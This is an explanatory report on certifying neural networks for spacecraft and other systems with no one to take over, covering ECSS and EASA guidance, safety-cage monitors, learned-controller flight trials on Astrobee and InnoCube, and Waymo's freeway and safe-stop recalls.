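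ECSS intends the handbook for software in criticality categories B, C and D, but not A. Networks can still be used in some functions whose failure could kill someone, because the category also depends on whether the spacecraft has another way to prevent the harm.

| Worst result of a failure | Category with no backup | Category with a suitable backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a death | A | B |
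| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |

The backup can be hardware, software or an operating procedure. If it is software that protects against a catastrophe, it must meet the rules for category A. A network could help land a crew as category B software, provided that category A software could prevent a catastrophe if the network failed. Close to the ground, where a simple backup may be unable to finish the landing or abort, the same network would be in category A, and the handbook offers no way to approve a network in that category.

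### The safety cage

ECSS recommends putting a network inside a *safety cage*, a set of rules that stops the system from reaching a catastrophic state. The simplex architecture is one way to build a cage, but others use extra sensors, electrical switches or a person with a veto. Engineers identify the catastrophic states and the warning states from which the system can still avoid them. In a warning state, the cage blocks a change or forces one. For example, it could reject a command that would raise the pressure in a propellant pipe above the pipe's limit.

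ECSS uses the example of a lunar lander with a network that estimates its height and decides when to fire its engine. Firing too early wastes fuel, which the lander may be able to spare, but firing too late causes a crash. Engineers could add a second laser sensor or a camera. They could also run a less precise conventional program alongside the network and check whether the incoming measurements resemble the training data. If the two height estimates disagree, a referee program selects one. It can favour the conventional program as the lander nears the ground.

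Another example is a spacecraft that approaches a satellite and uses a network to measure the distance between them from camera images. A *Kalman filter*, a program that combines measurements with a model of the spacecraft's motion, calculates the range the distance should fall in. If the network's measurement is outside that range, the spacecraft can fall back on other sensors or move away. This check protects well against sudden errors. But if the filter also uses the network's measurements, a slowly growing error can shift the range with it, so engineers need at least one estimate that never uses the network.

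The handbook recommends "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because two networks may fail for the same reason. ECSS also warns that a cage can be too tight for the network to be of much use, or loose enough to let a dangerous error through. Handing control to the backup can take the vehicle through unsafe states. For category B, the network and the cage should share as little power, memory and data wiring as possible.

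ECSS expects that better verification will eventually allow some safety-critical networks to fly without a safety cage, but current verifiers cannot handle realistic aerospace vision networks. ESA is funding a later project with KP Labs and Airbus to develop a plan and software for verifying and validating learned components. Its three test cases are vision-based navigation, finding anomalies in satellite telemetry, and Earth observation. The partners hope to extend the handbook and move towards an industry-wide standard.

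### Learning assurance and ARP6983/ED-324

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aircraft, but its work on AI has influenced the space industry, and the ECSS handbook borrows its definitions. EASA's main idea is *learning assurance*, which The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines as activities that give confidence that the training data are correct and complete and that the network will perform well on data it has not seen. EASA added this because conventional software assurance has no step for checking the data a program learned from.

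EASA also introduced the *ML constituent*, which groups a network with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Engineers normally divide an aircraft system into hardware and software items and set requirements for each. With an ML constituent, they can instead set requirements for the whole group, for example that it estimate position to within 50 metres in stated conditions.

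SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are turning these ideas into a detailed development process in a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A company could use it to show that it meets a regulator's rules, but only if the regulator accepts it for that purpose. The first version covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning and frozen (they stop learning before they fly).

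The standard is late. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

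EASA's rules are also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to publish its responses to comments on its first proposal, NPA 2025-07. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its guidance to individual certification projects through *special conditions*, extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover.

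| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| NASA handbook, topic 8.25 | Guidance | All AI, including language models and agents |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Guidance since November 2024 | Software in categories B, C and D |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
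| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, comments closed in March 2026 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard | Frozen networks from supervised learning |

EASA (2026) uses the term "advanced automation", or Level 3, for AI that operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A lander that has to act before its crew can respond would be in Level 3 if EASA's scheme applied to spacecraft. Only the draft concept paper covers that level, and EASA (2026) describes the draft as an exploration and says more work will follow. European aviation guidance is therefore currently most complete for systems in which a person can step in.

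### The same landing under four policies

In a hypothetical crewed lunar lander, a network compares camera pictures with a map to estimate the lander's position over the ground. The network is usually accurate to within 20 metres. The lander also has inertial sensors, which estimate position by adding up measured accelerations. Small errors accumulate, so late in the descent the inertial estimate could be wrong by up to 200 metres. A laser measures the height accurately and independently of both.

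Engineers have proposed excluding such a network from critical functions, admitting it behind a trusted monitor, admitting it on direct evidence, or using it only for design or advice. An organisation can support more than one of these approaches. NASA, for instance, recommends exclusion by default but allows exceptions based on a safety case.

### Excluding networks from critical functions

The ECSS handbook's limit on category A also partly excludes learned components. When work on the handbook began, Brauer (2021), in *Handbook*, argued on behalf of Airbus that the main reason is that ECSS's quality rules suit deterministic control algorithms and so cannot verify a learning system for critical uses. If critical software must pass those rules and no other evidence can take their place, learned components are excluded from those uses.

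Without the network, the example lander would have to rely on its inertial sensors. To land safely it would need clear ground for 200 metres around its target instead of 20, which is 100 times the area. A programme with many large, level sites to choose from might accept this. But if the scientific goal or a supply of ice is among boulders, excluding the network could mean giving up the landing.

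The programme could use a conventional image-matching program instead. Engineers could read its code, but they would still have to test it on pictures to judge how well it recognised terrain. ECSS accepts that very large rule-based systems can behave as unpredictably as learned ones. It recommends special verification for AI whenever a simple decision tree cannot describe the system's decisions. A policy that excludes networks but accepts any handwritten program may therefore replace one poorly understood component with another.

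Excluding learned components makes most sense when a conventional program is good enough and engineers can show that it is. A docking speed limit is an example, because a short formula expresses it exactly.

### Admitting a network behind a trusted monitor

The ECSS working group supports this approach for functions that have a suitable backup. The approach assumes that a trusted system can recognise a dangerous output, that there is time to respond, and that the backup has somewhere safe to take the vehicle.

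The laser makes it easy to monitor the example lander's height. Its position over the ground is harder to monitor because the only independent estimate is the inertial one. The monitor could reject any network estimate more than 200 metres from the inertial one, but if the inertial estimate were 200 metres too far east and the network's were another 200 metres east of that, the monitor would accept a 400-metre error.

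Accepting the network's estimate could therefore be worse than using the inertial sensors alone. A monitor cannot check a measurement more precisely than its own information allows. If the inertial sensors were accurate to 20 metres, the monitor would work very well, but the lander would hardly need the network.

The arrangement would still work at a site with 400 metres of clear ground in every direction, because no accepted position error could put the lander among boulders. The network would then usually bring the crew closer to their supplies, and nobody's life would depend on its accuracy. At a smaller site, the programme would need either a better independent sensor, such as a radio beacon on the surface, or direct evidence about the network.

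### Admitting a network on direct evidence

EASA's learning assurance is designed to produce this kind of evidence. In *Aerosafe*, the European spacecraft manufacturer Thales Alenia Space (2025) proposes a method for the space industry that adapts AMLAS, a general method for assuring machine learning, to ECSS's development reviews. Engineers assign safety requirements to the network, control the quality of its data and check its training and deployment at each review. For the most critical systems, the method adds independent verification and validation.

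The premise is that good enough evidence about the data, the training and the finished network can justify relying on the network, even without a complete proof. Suppose the example lander is safe as long as its position error is below 100 metres, and the programme wants larger errors on no more than 1 landing in 10,000. By the rule given earlier, engineers would need about 30,000 independent landings without such an error. They can run that many only in simulation, so the safety case depends on how closely the simulated Moon resembles the real one.

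NASA warns of "model-of-model risk" when a network learns from simulated data, because the errors of one model add to those of the other. If the lander's map were displaced by 150 metres and the simulator generated images from the same map, the network could pass all 30,000 tests and still miss its target on the Moon by 150 metres. More tests in the same simulator would not reveal the fault. An independent team could find it by making test images from another spacecraft's pictures, which is a practical reason for the separate review that Thales proposes.

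Direct evidence is most convincing when engineers can collect plenty of realistic data. An airport runway is a good case because aircraft can photograph it on every approach, while a new lunar site has no earlier landings to provide images. EASA commissioned a two-year research project called MLEAP to find concrete ways to meet its learning assurance objectives. This included finding methods for judging whether data are complete and representative, though such methods can't supply missing images.

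### Using networks only for design or advice

Under this policy, a network may help people but may not directly control the vehicle. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial takes this position on its cockpit system FOR-DEC AI, which organises information and compares options for a flight crew. The company says, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." The argument for this policy is that a person or a conventional program will catch the network's mistakes before they cause harm.

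For the lunar landing, engineers could use a network on the ground to pick craters that would be good landmarks. They would check each crater on the map, and the lander would carry only the checked list and a conventional program to match it with the camera's view. EASA similarly suggests that an aviation tool whose output people rely on should face checks in proportion to the risk, but that a tool may need no formal qualification if people independently verify everything it produces. The docking controllers designed by language models (see the previous section) met this condition because an independent checker verified their proofs.

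Advice during the descent is less safe than it seems. Suppose the network's position estimate appears on a display when the lander is 100 metres up and descending at 5 metres per second. The crew have about 20 seconds to compare it with the view from the window, decide whether to believe it and move the lander. If shadows hide the ground, they have nothing to compare it with and will probably follow the display, so the network will in effect be steering.

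EASA therefore cautions that putting a person in the loop is not enough. NASA recommends measuring how often people override the AI, but a crew that never overrides the network may have checked it every time or not at all. Simulator sessions with deliberate errors on the display would show which. If crews followed a wrong position as readily as a right one, the network would need the same assurance as one that steered the lander directly.

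### When exclusion costs lives or missions

The main objection to excluding networks is that a lander without one also carries risk. EASA makes a version of this argument, stating that some AI brings safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. It gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound. If a network prevents more crashes than it causes, more people will die without it. On an uncrewed flight, leaving it out can mean losing the spacecraft or keeping it away from the most interesting sites.

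The difficulty is that a network may have a serious flaw that nobody has found. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of losing the lander without the network, *r*<sub>1</sub> the chance with a good network, and *r*<sub>2</sub> the chance with a flawed one. If *q* is the probability that the network is flawed, admitting it lowers the expected losses only when

(1 − *q*) × *r*<sub>1</sub> + *q* × *r*<sub>2</sub> < *r*<sub>0</sub>.

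Suppose that a lander crashes on 1 landing in 500 with a good network and 1 in 10 with a flawed one, and that a monitor would reduce the crash rate with a flawed network to 1 in 50. The table gives the highest value of *q* at which admitting the network would still be worthwhile.

| Crash rate without the network | Highest acceptable *q*, no monitor | Highest acceptable *q*, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
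| 1 in 100 | 8% | 44% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.5% | 3% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the objection is stronger when conventional landings are safer. If they are dangerous, a programme can accept considerable doubt about the network, especially if a monitor checks its outputs. But even a small chance of a hidden flaw is reason enough to leave the network out when conventional landings are already nearly as safe as a good network could make them.

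Supporters of exclusion can reply that nobody knows *q*. Engineers estimate it from the same tests that may have missed the flaw, and a developer who wants the network to fly may estimate it too low. Regulators therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use AI. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. EASA likewise insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. A programme can also choose a larger landing site or postpone the flight, so a landing that uses the network should be compared with the best conventional plan, not just with the same landing without the network.

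This reply is convincing for a voluntary mission such as a first lunar landing. It is weaker in an emergency, when a crew must land and cannot wait for a better sensor. It also does not justify demanding strong evidence about the network while accepting a guess about the conventional system. Engineers should run both systems through the same simulated landings, including those that are difficult for either one.

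Programmes can gather some real evidence without depending on the network. ECSS lists *shadow deployment*, the shadow mode described earlier, among the ways to introduce an upgraded algorithm. A cargo lander could carry the position network in shadow mode, and engineers could compare its estimates with the true path after each flight. This would expose a displaced map on the first landing, but measuring rare errors would take far more flights.

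## What has been tested and flown

Trained networks have steered a few small satellites and robots in space, but most of the research has not been tested there. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that the evidence still comes mainly from simulation. The flights differ in how much the software could decide and in what protected the vehicle from the software's errors.

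### Remote Agent and Perseverance

Remote Agent, the first AI program to run a spacecraft, used rules that people had written. In May 1999 NASA let it command the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. Controllers gave the program goals, and it planned the observations and turns needed to meet them. Conventional control laws carried out the turns.

During the experiment, Remote Agent stopped making progress because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, a fault called a *deadlock*. One task had checked for a new event and found none, but the other sent its signal just before the first began waiting, so the first task missed it. Controllers on Earth noticed and ended that run. The probe was in no danger, since it was coasting through empty space and still had its normal software.

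*Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (2014) reports that engineers had used SPIN, a *model checker* that explores the possible orders of events in a program, on Remote Agent's plan execution module. They had found a similar error in a different part of the code before the flight. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes another tool that found the deadlock in a small model of the software and produced an eight-step sequence leading to it. Ordinary tests can easily miss a fault that depends on split-second timing, but a tool can search for it systematically when the software consists of readable rules.

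The Perseverance rover also drives itself using mostly handwritten rules. People on Earth choose a destination and mark areas to avoid. The rover builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images, checks possible paths for obstacles and picks one. The signal delay prevents anyone from correcting it during the drive. If it finds no safe path, it stops and waits for instructions. On firm ground, it can wait for days.

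In December 2025 an AI model planned two drives by the Perseverance rover, using images and terrain data to choose points along the route. Engineers on Earth checked the plans in a simulation of the rover before sending them. The model therefore had less authority than the rover's older software, which acts on Mars without anyone's approval.

### Learned components in flight

The table lists the flight trials of learned components in rough order of authority, from least to most.

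| Trial | What the learned component chose | What could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance drives, December 2025 | Points along a route, on Earth | Engineers, before they sent the plan |
| Astrobee planning, February 2025 | A first guess at a path | A conventional path planner and ground operators |
| 6U CubeSat, published October 2026 | The direction to point a sensor | Runtime assurance, with results still to come |
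| InnoCube, from October 2025 | The torque of the reaction wheels | Automatic shutdown |
| Astrobee control, May 2025 | The force and torque on the robot | Automatic switch to the standard controller |

### A network that only suggests a path

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that flies inside the ISS using electric fans. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a neural network to speed up its path planning, as described in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*. The conventional planner starts with a guess, usually a straight line, and improves it repeatedly until the path obeys the limits on speed, thrust and distance from obstacles. The network supplies a better starting guess, having been trained on about 13,000 problems the planner had already solved on the ground.

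On 13 February 2025 the robot flew 18 trajectories, some around virtual obstacles. It flew each route once with the network's guess and once without.

| Type of path | Planning steps without the network | Planning steps with it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement | 2,096 | 2,357 |
| Movement with rotation | 634 | 254 |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 |

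The network cut the planner's work by more than half for rotations and by about half for familiar obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the path it suggested often went straight through the obstacle, and the planner had to repair it. This distribution shift delayed the robot, but the planner still applied the same safety limits to every path.

Average planning time for unfamiliar obstacles rose from 11.2 to 12.7 seconds. The extra 1.5 seconds makes little difference for a robot that can hover, but it could matter for a lander in the last seconds of its descent.

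The most serious practical problem was position estimation, which happens outside the network. Astrobee locates itself by recognising visual features, and its estimate drifted in parts of the station with few of them. Even a good path from the planner could then start from the wrong position. Banerjee and colleagues chose areas with more features, added a way to abort the flight and kept operators ready to take over.

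### A satellite that chose where to point

In their 2026 framework for spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues report a test on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The satellite had to point a sensor in a set direction while keeping the Sun out of view. A network trained by reinforcement learning chose each orientation, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned it to match.

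Before the flight, the team tested the network in increasingly realistic conditions.

| Test | What was real | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The network only | Thousands |
| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor and a twin of the attitude control board | 8 |

The team also used a more detailed simulation between the first two stages. In the processor and hardware tests, a separate computer simulated the satellite's motion and sent the result of each command back to the network. This setup could show whether a poor command led to a worse situation and then to another poor command, whereas replaying recorded data would have shown only that the software ran.

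Ten realistic tests on the processor revealed two problems that thousands of simple tests had missed. The network was sending new commands before the satellite had settled from the last turn, so the team made it send them less often. The calculation of the commands also contained an error. The team did not test broken sensors or actuators in the hardware setup, so the ground tests provide little evidence of how the network would handle them.

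In orbit, the network pointed the sensor correctly until the Sun came close, and then turned it away. The satellite's attitude usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulated attitude, with the largest differences after big turns. The team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. The match is good evidence that the model of the satellite was accurate, but weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

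### What the watchdog predicted

The team also applied BetterNet, the hidden-unit watchdog described earlier, to data from the flight. The network's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. This warning came almost six minutes before the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from its target, at about 1,250 seconds, and broke the pointing requirement.

The network stopped pointing at the target to keep the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, which was not a malfunction. When the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target direction, no controller can meet both requirements, because any direction within 30 degrees of the target is less than 45 degrees from the Sun. BetterNet gave useful warning that the satellite would stop doing its job, but not of an impending network error.

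A conventional program might have given the same warning, since the Sun's path across a satellite's sky is easy to calculate. BetterNet's score for unfamiliar conditions correctly stayed low because the situation resembled the simulated ones, so the flight did not test whether the watchdog can recognise something new. A single event is also not enough to estimate how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm.

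Hobbs and colleagues credit the network with avoiding the Sun. They leave the full results for the satellite's runtime assurance to later work, so readers cannot yet judge how often it had to correct the network's commands, or how well it did.

### A network that turned a satellite

A network developed at the University of Würzburg had more direct control of its spacecraft, InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained the network entirely in simulation to choose each wheel's torque once a second. An earlier European project planned for a learned component to adjust a conventional controller's commands in orbit on the OPS-SAT satellite, but full control by the AI never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

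On 30 October 2025, the Würzburg network rotated the InnoCube satellite for the first time. It took 114 seconds to bring the satellite within 1 degree of its target on all three axes.

A safety cage of the kind ECSS recommends ran alongside the network. Software limited the torque and speed of the wheels, and the cage was set to shut the controller down if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. Experiments lasted no more than 15 minutes. After a shutdown the satellite could be left to tumble, because the solar panels on its long sides would still collect enough power. The cage never had to intervene, so the trial produced no evidence about how well it would work in an emergency.

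The real wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. After being switched on, they could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and each wheel started at a different time. Their measured speed sometimes jumped when their real speed had not changed. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, so the satellite took longer to reach its target. None of these faults had occurred in training, but the network kept control through all of them.

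It was also slower in orbit than in simulation. Six identical turns took 36 to 38 seconds each in the simulator and 44 to 96 seconds on the satellite. Final accuracy, which is what matters for pointing a camera, was similar, but the extra time could matter much more for a manoeuvre with a deadline.

| Test | Network reached the 1-degree goal | Standard controller reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated turns | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
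| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

This comparison favours the network because engineers had tuned the standard controller by hand for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was only 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present the figures as a reference rather than a contest, and note that the standard controller moved the satellite more smoothly.

The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's own gyroscopes, which measure rotation. InnoCube had no precise outside reference, such as a camera that tracks stars. If the gyroscopes drifted, the network would steer by the wrong readings, and the data would still show the satellite on target.

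### A network that flew a robot

On 27 May 2025, a neural network controlled both the position and rotation of an Astrobee robot. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network replaced the part of the robot's software that calculates the force and torque for each movement. The team had trained the network in simulation with varied destinations and robot masses, then tested it in another simulator and on a robot floating on a cushion of air.

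The robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. It left its dock, turned and moved correctly, but its first attempt to dock again failed. When its position error exceeded a set threshold, the software automatically switched from the network to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then ordered a second attempt, and the network docked the robot while the link to the ground was down.

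This is a single example of the simplex architecture working as intended in space. The cause of the failed docking is uncertain, but Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's movement introduced an error into the robot's estimate of its position. The standard controller relies on that estimate too, so a larger error could have made both controllers fail. The backup's task was also undemanding, because a weightless robot can hover easily.

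The network performed worse than the standard controller in simulation and on the ground. In flight, it met Astrobee's criteria for success but performed worse than an idealised simulation of the standard controller. Chapin and colleagues expect networks to be more beneficial in harder tasks, such as recovering from a failed thruster or moving an object of unknown mass.

### Drones standing in for spacecraft

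Ground tests have tested runtime assurance harder than the published flights have. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used small drones in a laboratory to imitate one spacecraft flying around another to inspect it. The four networks they selected had success rates of 40% to 93% in simulation.

A filter based on control barrier functions corrected unsafe commands. Its rules limited the craft's speed, required it to slow down near the other spacecraft and kept it from colliding. At 50 metres, the strictest rule allowed a speed of about 0.3 metres per second. With one network, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits, which reduced fuel use but left some points uninspected.

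To test collision avoidance, the team used a conventional controller designed to steer towards the other spacecraft. The two craft would touch when their centres were 10 metres apart. With perfect simulated data, the filter stopped the simulated craft at that distance. With the drone's measured position, the filter pushed the craft back only after it had crossed the 10-metre line, which would have been a collision in orbit.

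The scale made the test harsh. One metre in the simulated orbit was about 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory, so a small wobble of the drone looked like a large movement of the spacecraft. But the filter's safety proof assumed accurate measurements, and the boundary had no margin for error. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using a filter that allows for disturbances.

Measured data also made one network's thrust commands jump back and forth, and the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall. A separate safety system on the drone prevented a crash. It used the drone's own physics and did not depend on the spacecraft filter, so the team could test an unreliable controller.

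### Is a flight computer fast enough?

A filter that calculates the right command too late gives no protection. A second study, *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), timed inspection networks on three commercial processors and one designed to tolerate some radiation. On the radiation-tolerant processor, the network alone took about 0.025 milliseconds. The table shows the times for the network and a filter together.

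| How the filter checks a command | Typical time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| With a stored formula for the safe set | 0.15 ms | 2 ms |
| By simulating a backup in 10-second steps | 0.5 to 0.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| By simulating a backup in 1-second steps | 5 to 6 ms | 10 ms |
| By solving a nonlinear problem for one future moment | 4 to 13 ms | Stopped after 60 seconds |

The first three methods are easily fast enough for a controller that acts once a second. The last one usually is too, but in a few cases it had found no answer after a minute, during which a craft moving at 1 metre per second would travel 60 metres. Designers who looked only at typical times would miss this danger. To deal with it, designers could set a deadline after which a simpler backup takes over, or avoid the method. Dunlap and colleagues recommend it only when the filter cannot run often enough for the stored-formula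 method, and they expect a better solver to shorten the delays.

ECSS requires proof of the worst-case run time, which the slowest run in a test cannot provide because a rarer input could take longer. The study also did not test any *radiation-hardened* processors, the type best suited to long missions in high orbits.

### No crewed spacecraft so far

No learned component is publicly known to have had safety-critical control of a crewed spacecraft. The Astrobee trials came closest to people, because the robot flew inside an occupied space station. But the robot was small, with low-powered fans, and nobody depended on it for transport or life support.

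Djebko and colleagues describe 16 turns in which a network reached its target. If these were independent and representative, they would rule out only failure rates above about 17% at 95% confidence. InnoCube could gather more evidence fairly easily, since it can make seven turns in a 15-minute session. After 215 sessions without a failure, it would have made about 1,500 turns, which would lower that limit on the failure rate to 1 in 500. That would be strong evidence about turning InnoCube, but it would not apply to landing a crew on the Moon.

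Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments concentrated on attitude control because it is easier to learn and safer to test than control of movement from place to place. If a network turns a small satellite the wrong way, engineers can usually switch the network off and recover. But if a network has pushed a capsule towards a station, the capsule keeps moving after the network is switched off. From 10 metres away, at 0.2 metres per second, it would hit the station in 50 seconds unless something else fired the thrusters.

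The trials also had no crew who might need to take over. Ground operators restarted Astrobee's docking after the standard controller had made the robot safe, so they had time to decide what to do. The trial therefore did not test a hurried takeover.

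## Cars, aircraft, ships and medical devices with no one to take over

A driverless taxi has no driver, a drone's pilot can lose the radio link, and an insulin pump works while its wearer sleeps. Like a spacecraft, each may have to deal with a fault before any person can. Four questions show how hard that will be:

- Is there a state in which the system can safely wait?
- How long does it take to get there?
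- What must keep working in the meantime?
- Who can help afterwards?

The times in the table are rough.

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | What must keep working | Who can help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car on a city street | Parked at the kerb | Seconds to a minute | Brakes, steering, sensors | Remote staff, roadside crews, police |
| Driverless car on a freeway | Off the road, or on the shoulder | Ten seconds to several minutes | The same, at high speed | The same, but at more risk to themselves |
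| Small drone | On the ground | A minute to land, longer to fly home | Motors, battery, navigation | Its pilot |
| Large uncrewed aircraft | On a runway | Minutes to hours | Engine, flight controls, navigation | Its pilot, if the link returns |
| Cargo ship | At anchor or holding position | Minutes to hours | Power, steering, navigation | Remote operators, tugs |
| Insulin pump | None that lasts | A second to stop, hours for the insulin to wear off | Glucose sensor, alarm | The wearer or someone nearby |
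| Robotic spacecraft in a stable orbit | Safe mode | Minutes | Attitude control, power, radio | Controllers on Earth |
| Crewed lunar lander near the ground | Landed, or back in orbit | Seconds to land, minutes to reach orbit | Engine, steering, navigation | Only its own crew |

### How a driverless car gives up a trip

In SAE International's vocabulary for automated driving, a *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A driverless taxi has to reach this state without help. A partly automated car may prompt its driver to take over instead, and a surprised driver can have the same difficulties as a surprised pilot.

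"Minimal" means only the least risk available at the time. A taxi with one broken camera might drive to a car park, but one that has lost its steering can only brake in its lane. Braking from 65 miles per hour (about 29 metres per second) at 3 metres per second squared takes about 10 seconds and 140 metres. Crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder takes longer, and the steering, sensors and software must work throughout. The car therefore has to be fail-operational, but only for the short time it takes to stop.

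Pulling over can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged her about 6 metres.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has remote staff who advise its cars but do not drive them. When a street is blocked, a person can look at the camera images and suggest a way round, but the car's software still controls the brakes and steering and can reject the suggestion. This arrangement tolerates a poor connection because a car that has already stopped can wait for advice. With half a second of delay, a remote driver would see a car travelling at 65 miles per hour about 15 metres behind its true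 position. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who would not call this autonomous driving because people play such a large part behind the scenes.

Outside help is useful mainly once a car is stationary. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a rule requiring companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. That is fast enough for a firefighter who needs a parked car moved, but a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 870 metres in that time.

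### When a stopped car is the hazard

Suppose a driverless car stops in a freeway lane just beyond a crest, and a driver approaching from behind at 65 miles per hour first sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, they need about 114 metres to stop, so they would hit the stopped car at about 45 miles per hour.

On city streets, the more common danger is that other traffic, including ambulances, gets held up. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later said its cars could treat a junction with unlit signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which piled up.

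Remote assistance can fail this way even if every car and every assistant performs well. If 1,000 cars each ask one question every 100 minutes, and each answer takes a minute, ten assistants are just enough. If a power cut makes each car ask every 5 minutes, the company needs 200. The power cut is a common cause that defeats the safeguard for the whole fleet at once.

San Diego's transit agency opposed Waymo's expansion and cited the San Francisco power cut, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). It feared that stopped cars would block buses and trolley tracks. The commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during large disruptions, then approved the expansion in August 2026. They ruled that the objection was outside their review, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether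 the cars can operate safely on the road.

California's emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars. Any car already inside must leave, according to the California DMV, so a car whose only response to a problem is to stop could not comply.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo's main problem on freeways in 2026 was cars that failed to stop. The American Bazaar (2026) reported at least 13 cases of Waymo robotaxis driving into sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. The software had either missed the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 of its driving systems in June, according to NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides resumed gradually from 29 July.

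The corrections did not prevent at least eight more such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall filing cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. It is unclear whether these are the three cars that led California to act, because Sataua dates that incident to 5 November, the day before the update.

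On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It also cited a car that had apparently tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the company later issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

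A minimal risk condition is useful only if the software detects when it is needed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that in April 2026 came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mile-per-hour limit. The resulting recall covered software that could slow the car and then drive it into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). The car could have stopped on dry road, but the software only slowed it down.

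The car also has to determine when to start again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier fault in which Waymo cars stopped for school buses, then moved off while the buses still had their lights flashing or stop arms out. The hand-signal recall concerns a similar mistake. Engineers who design latched backup controllers must also decide what conditions have to be met before normal driving resumes.

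### What a good average leaves out

Waymo's overall record is good. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

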